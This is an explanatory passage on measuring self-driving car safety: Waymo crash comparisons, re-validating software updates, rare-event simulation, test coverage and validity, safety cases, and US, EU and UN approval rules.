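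Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in that period, but this is weak evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or about 1.1 times per 50 million miles. At that rate, a fleet of ordinary drivers would have a one-in-three chance of no fatal crashes over 50 million miles. It would have about six over 271 million miles, so a useful comparison of deaths may soon be possible.

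The choice of human benchmark matters more than the statistical intervals show. Waymo's benchmark for any injury is 3.77 crashes per million miles, while the IIHS figure is 1.49. In San Francisco, the figures are 6.71 and 1.27. Waymo's benchmark is higher partly because it corrects for unreported crashes and partly because it gives more weight to the busy streets where Waymo's cars work, while the IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland.

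Waymo's own injury rate of 0.67 is 55% below the IIHS benchmark. This comparison is unfair to Waymo, since its count includes minor complaints that a human driver might never report, but it is useful as a pessimistic figure. Waymo's cars have a lower injury rate than either benchmark, though the size of the reduction depends on which one is chosen.

Robotaxis often drive with nobody inside, so fewer people are there to get hurt. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared the crashes of all US operators with a national sample of crashes involving human drivers. Someone was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When the driverless cars had passengers, the share was 44%, so empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. That reply is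 persuasive about the overall reduction, but it doesn't show how much of the drop in injuries comes from better driving.

Researchers who use incident reports also depend on the operators' descriptions. Jang used a language model to sort the reports. The recorded points of contact showed that the self-driving car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model classified only seven of them that way because it tended to follow the operator's framing. Jang therefore used the contact records for the main result. In serious rear-end crashes, the self-driving car was about an eighth as likely to be the rear vehicle as the front one, while human drivers were equally likely to be in either position.

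Critics also think the average human driver is too low a benchmark. Teoh and colleagues note that human crash rates include impaired, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a lower rate doesn't make a car "safe". Insurance data allow a slightly stricter comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles that used human drivers in recent cars with modern driver assistance as one of its benchmarks. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

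All of this concerns one company, Waymo, in a few places. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' objection that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and says the federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage, but its competitors don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

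### What survives a software update

The formula for N assumes that every mile tests the same car. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini as saying that the inference assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". That assumption fails whenever an update changes the driving software or the service enters a new city, which changes how the car is used.

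Strictly, each new software release would start with no road miles as evidence. Suppose a company drives 4 million miles a week and updates its software every six weeks, so that each release drives 24 million miles. At Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, that distance would produce about five serious crashes, so a release with none is probably safer than human drivers. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the expected number of deaths over the same distance is only about 0.26, so no release would drive far enough to show whether its death rate is lower.

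Waymo pools data from its releases instead. It argues that researchers have long done the same with earlier safety technology, such as automatic emergency braking, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet is growing. Pooling measures what the service has done for road safety so far, but it's a poor way to judge the newest release. If that release were only as safe as human drivers, it would add about two serious crashes in 10 million miles, and the pooled reduction would still be above 90%.

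Bayesian methods offer a middle course, because they let a developer state how far it trusts the old evidence and then revise that trust. Say engineers are 90% confident that an update is as safe as the last version, with about one serious crash per 90 million miles, and fear that it is otherwise no better than a human driver. Ten million miles without a serious crash are likely if the update is good (90%) and unlikely if it is bad (12%). Bayes' rule gives

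chance that the update is bad = (0.1 × 0.12) / (0.1 × 0.12 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 1.5%

Perhaps three weeks of driving have cut the probability that the update is bad from 10% to 1.5%. We can repeat the calculation for deaths, assuming that a good update causes a fifth as many as human drivers do. Ten million miles without a death are 98% likely if the update is good and 90% likely if it is bad, so the probability that it is bad falls only from 10% to about 9%. Confidence about deaths therefore still depends almost entirely on the engineers' original 90% estimate.

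Another method gives less weight to miles driven on earlier software. At a weight of 10%, Waymo's 271 million miles would count as about 27 million for the next release. Actuaries use a similar weighting, called credibility, to set premiums when past claims only partly resemble future ones.

No formula supplies the 90% or the discount. For ordinary code, a developer might justify a high figure by showing that the update changed only one function. For a retrained network, the developer has to replay old failures and rerun a large set of tests. A high figure is even harder to justify for a new ODD, because miles on city streets, however many, should count for almost nothing when assessing how the car handles a closed freeway lane.

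### Simulation and the curse of rarity

Developers can test each release over far more miles in simulation than on the road. Waymo says that its AI critic, a separate model used to find bad driving, examines tens of billions of simulated miles. The company found that replaying recorded traffic isn't enough, because the other cars don't respond to the self-driving car. If it brakes earlier than the car in the recording did, the car behind may pass through it. In a closed-loop simulation, the other drivers react to what the self-driving car does.

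Simulating ordinary traffic still wastes nearly all of the computing, because dangerous events are so rare that most data contain almost no information about them. Henry Liu and Shuo Feng called this the "curse of rarity" in a 2024 paper. This rarity makes it hard to train a network on dangerous events and to measure how the network handles them. To estimate any crash rate to within 20%, a tester needs to see about 96 crashes. If one simulated drive in a million ends in a crash, that takes about 96 million drives.

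Testers can escape part of the curse by making danger common and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one drive in 10,000, and the self-driving car crashes in 1% of those drives and in no others. The tester makes the sharp cut-in happen in half of all drives:

1. In 20,000 drives there are 10,000 sharp cut-ins and about 100 crashes.
2. The cut-ins were 5,000 times as common as in real traffic, so each crash counts as 1/5,000 of a crash.
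3. The estimated rate is 100 / 5,000 / 20,000, or one in a million.

Twenty thousand simulated drives have provided as much evidence as 100 million would have. But the tester had to know in advance that sharp cut-ins were dangerous and how often they happen on real roads. The method can't speed up the search for a danger that nobody has put into the simulator.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, applied a two-part examination to Autoware.Universe, a version of the open-source Autoware stack, in simulation and on a test track at the University of Michigan. Autoware showed only six of the examination's 14 driving competencies. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The list of eight missing competencies is more useful than the crash rate, because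 developers can see from it what to fix, while driving that bad would show up on the road within days anyway. The tests also uncovered previously unknown dangerous scenarios.

### How much of an ODD the tests cover

A list of 14 competencies may be incomplete. Braat and colleagues describe two measures from earlier work by De Gelder and others. The first is how much of the ODD the recorded scenarios cover, and the second is how much of the recorded driving fits the catalogue of scenario types.

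The cautious ODD in the earlier example allowed 12 combinations of road, weather, light and water. If the tests include nine of them, coverage by the first measure is 75%. If 2% of the recorded driving fits no type in the catalogue, coverage by the second is 98%, and engineers should search the remaining 2% for types they forgot. A developer needs both figures because the first measure counts only what the catalogue lists, so a catalogue without officers can still score 100% on it.

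Full coverage soon becomes impossible as the description gets more detailed. Ten attributes with four values each give 1,048,576 combinations. A common compromise is to cover every pair of values. There are only 720 pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen tests can include them all. Testing every pair would have exposed the error in the traffic-light code, where an officer waved the car on while a cyclist was in the way, but it could easily miss an error that appears only when an officer, a cyclist and an ambulance are all present.

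### Which tests mean anything

Many published tests of driving software show very little, according to a group that includes Joseph Sifakis, who shared the Turing Award for his work on automatic verification. Their paper, *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025), objects to two kinds of misleading result.

A false rejection happens when the car fails a test that no car could pass. If an obstacle appears 30 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s, and the car can brake at 6 m/s², it needs 33 m to stop and will hit the obstacle however good its software is. Test generators that search for crashes tend to find many scenes like this. A false acceptance happens when the car passes a test that even reckless software would pass. If a light stays green until the car has passed, careful and reckless software will both get through, so the result doesn't show which kind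 the car has.

Their other argument goes deeper, because it concerns what a valid test says about the situations nobody tested. Testers usually rely on two assumptions:

- **Rationality:** a car that passes a hard test will pass an easier one of the same kind. If it stops for a vehicle that pulls out 25 m ahead, it will also stop for one 35 m ahead.
- **Determinacy:** a car that completes a manoeuvre will also complete it when it starts from any point along the way.

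Rationality lets a tester find the shortest safe gap between 10 m and 60 m, to the nearest metre, in about six tests, by starting in the middle and repeatedly halving the range. Without it, each of the 51 whole-metre gaps needs its own test, and so does every gap in between.

Li and colleagues tested eight open driving systems and found that most lacked these properties. They conclude that testers can't currently get strong guarantees about such systems, and they want developers to design for rationality and determinacy from the start. If they are right, a coverage figure of 98% is weaker evidence than it seems, because passing a test at one point in the ODD gives little reason to expect a pass at nearby points.

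To avoid false rejections, Li and colleagues limit their argument to nominal conditions, in which other road users obey the law and there are no temporary construction sites. They say that tests outside those conditions need other techniques. Tests under nominal conditions are the easiest to interpret, but they leave out much of the long tail, including drivers who cut in illegally. Several of the 2026 recalls concerned construction zones and closed lanes.

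### When the simulator has the driver's blind spots

A simulator built from the same recordings as the driving network can have the same gaps. Suppose the network mishandles 100 kinds of event and the simulator can produce 90 of them. Once engineers find and fix all 90, the simulated failure rate falls to zero, but the network still mishandles the other ten on the road. Running more simulations would make the engineers more confident without exposing any of those ten.

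The highway simulator that Prebet and colleagues used left out hard braking in a similar way. They found the gap because they had a formal specification to compare the simulator with, but nobody has such a specification for a whole driving stack.

Waymo says that without a good critic the driver risks "grading its own homework". A separate critic helps most if it learned from different data or judges by different criteria, for the same reason that Littlewood and Rushby's second channel helps only when its failures don't coincide with the first one's. Waymo also says that driving without a human reveals novel situations that simulations or human supervisors "might unconsciously smooth over". Its recalls support this, since it learned that its cars could enter closed freeway lanes when they did so on the road, despite having simulated many times more miles than it had driven.

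Engineers can check a simulator against real driving by counting how often something happens on the road that the simulator has never produced or that it rated as harmless. If the count isn't falling, the simulated results deserve less weight.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Proofs, tests and road data each cover part of the problem, and a safety case joins them into one argument. It starts from a claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, splits that claim into smaller ones and attaches evidence to each. For the officer at the red light, part of it might look like this:

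| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The car enters on red only if the five other facts hold | a check of all 64 combinations |
| Perception gets those facts right at least 999 times in 1,000 | about 3,000 test scenes without an error |
| The car remembers the instruction when something hides the officer | simulations with buses and trucks in the way |
| The test scenes resemble real junctions | a count of signals that cars misread on the road |

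Only the first row is a proof, and it assumes the car perceives its surroundings correctly. The second row limits the strength of the whole argument, because the car may misjudge an officer once in 1,000 times even if everything else is perfect. Listing the claims separately makes it easier to see which one new evidence disproves. For example, the collision that led to Waymo's hand-signal recall would have disproved the third.

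UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets out what such a case should contain. It lists hazards and topics that the developer must address or justify leaving out, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a pass mark. It calls for independent assessment and requires measurements in service that would reveal a false claim, like the one in the table's last row.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. It sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. Analysis and testing reduce the known hazards, while exploratory driving and simulation uncover unknown ones so that engineers can deal with them. The standard requires an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, even though developers can't list the hazards they haven't found.

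Waymo has published an outline of its safety case, in which the top claim is that the driverless service has an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo divides the possible hazards between the vehicle's architecture, its driving behaviour and the company's operations, sets acceptance criteria for each and tests every candidate release against them. A separate review then assesses whether the process is sound. Waymo uses the crash comparisons afterwards to check whether the releases approved this way have been safe.

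The serious-injury figures suggest that on the whole it has. The same process also approved the software that drove into freeway construction zones, as one would expect if the criteria were weakest for rare situations. Waymo's description explains the method but does not give the scores of individual releases, so outsiders can judge little beyond the structure of the argument.

Another, older weakness of safety cases is that the people who write them usually want a particular answer. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe and treated the case as paperwork. An independent assessor helps, provided they look for reasons the claims might be false and don't just check that each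 claim has some evidence.

### What regulators accept

Major regulators ask developers of driving software for evidence of performance, evidence of a sound process, or both. None requires a developer to prove that its software is correct or to use software that a person can read.

US federal law requires the least before a car goes on sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, which mostly concern equipment such as brakes and lights, and no federal standard sets a driving test for the software. NHTSA can act after the sale, through compulsory crash reports, investigations and recalls. California also requires permits and staged test miles. It demands that Waymo show reliable detection of construction zones before returning to the freeways. Waymo could meet this performance requirement with any kind of software.

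The European Union approves vehicles before they go on sale. Its 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles (2022/1426) requires authorities to audit the manufacturer's safety analysis and safety management system, run tests on tracks and roads, and receive reports from vehicles in service. The manufacturer has to open its analysis to the assessors, so they can learn a good deal about the design, but the regulation doesn't require that they be able to trace a decision through the neural network. As adopted, it limited each vehicle type to 1,500 vehicles a year, which restricted the harm from anything the assessors missed.

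UN rules have also come to rely less on formulas as their scope has widened. Regulation 157, written for motorway traffic jams, could rely partly on a formula. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed a text on automated driving systems in general. This text has to apply to any ODD, and nobody has a formula for that, so it relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, physical tests and monitoring after release.

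Tesla's supervised system took a different approval route because it is legally classed as driver assistance, and the human remains responsible. Tesla applied to the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, under UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, and Article 39 of the EU's approval law, which allows exemptions for technology that existing rules don't fit. To get an exemption, a manufacturer must describe its tests and use the results to show that the vehicle is at least as safe as the existing rules require. An end-to-end network can meet that condition even if no one can interpret how it works, but the evidence covers the network and its human supervisor together, so it would not carry over to a version that drives alone.
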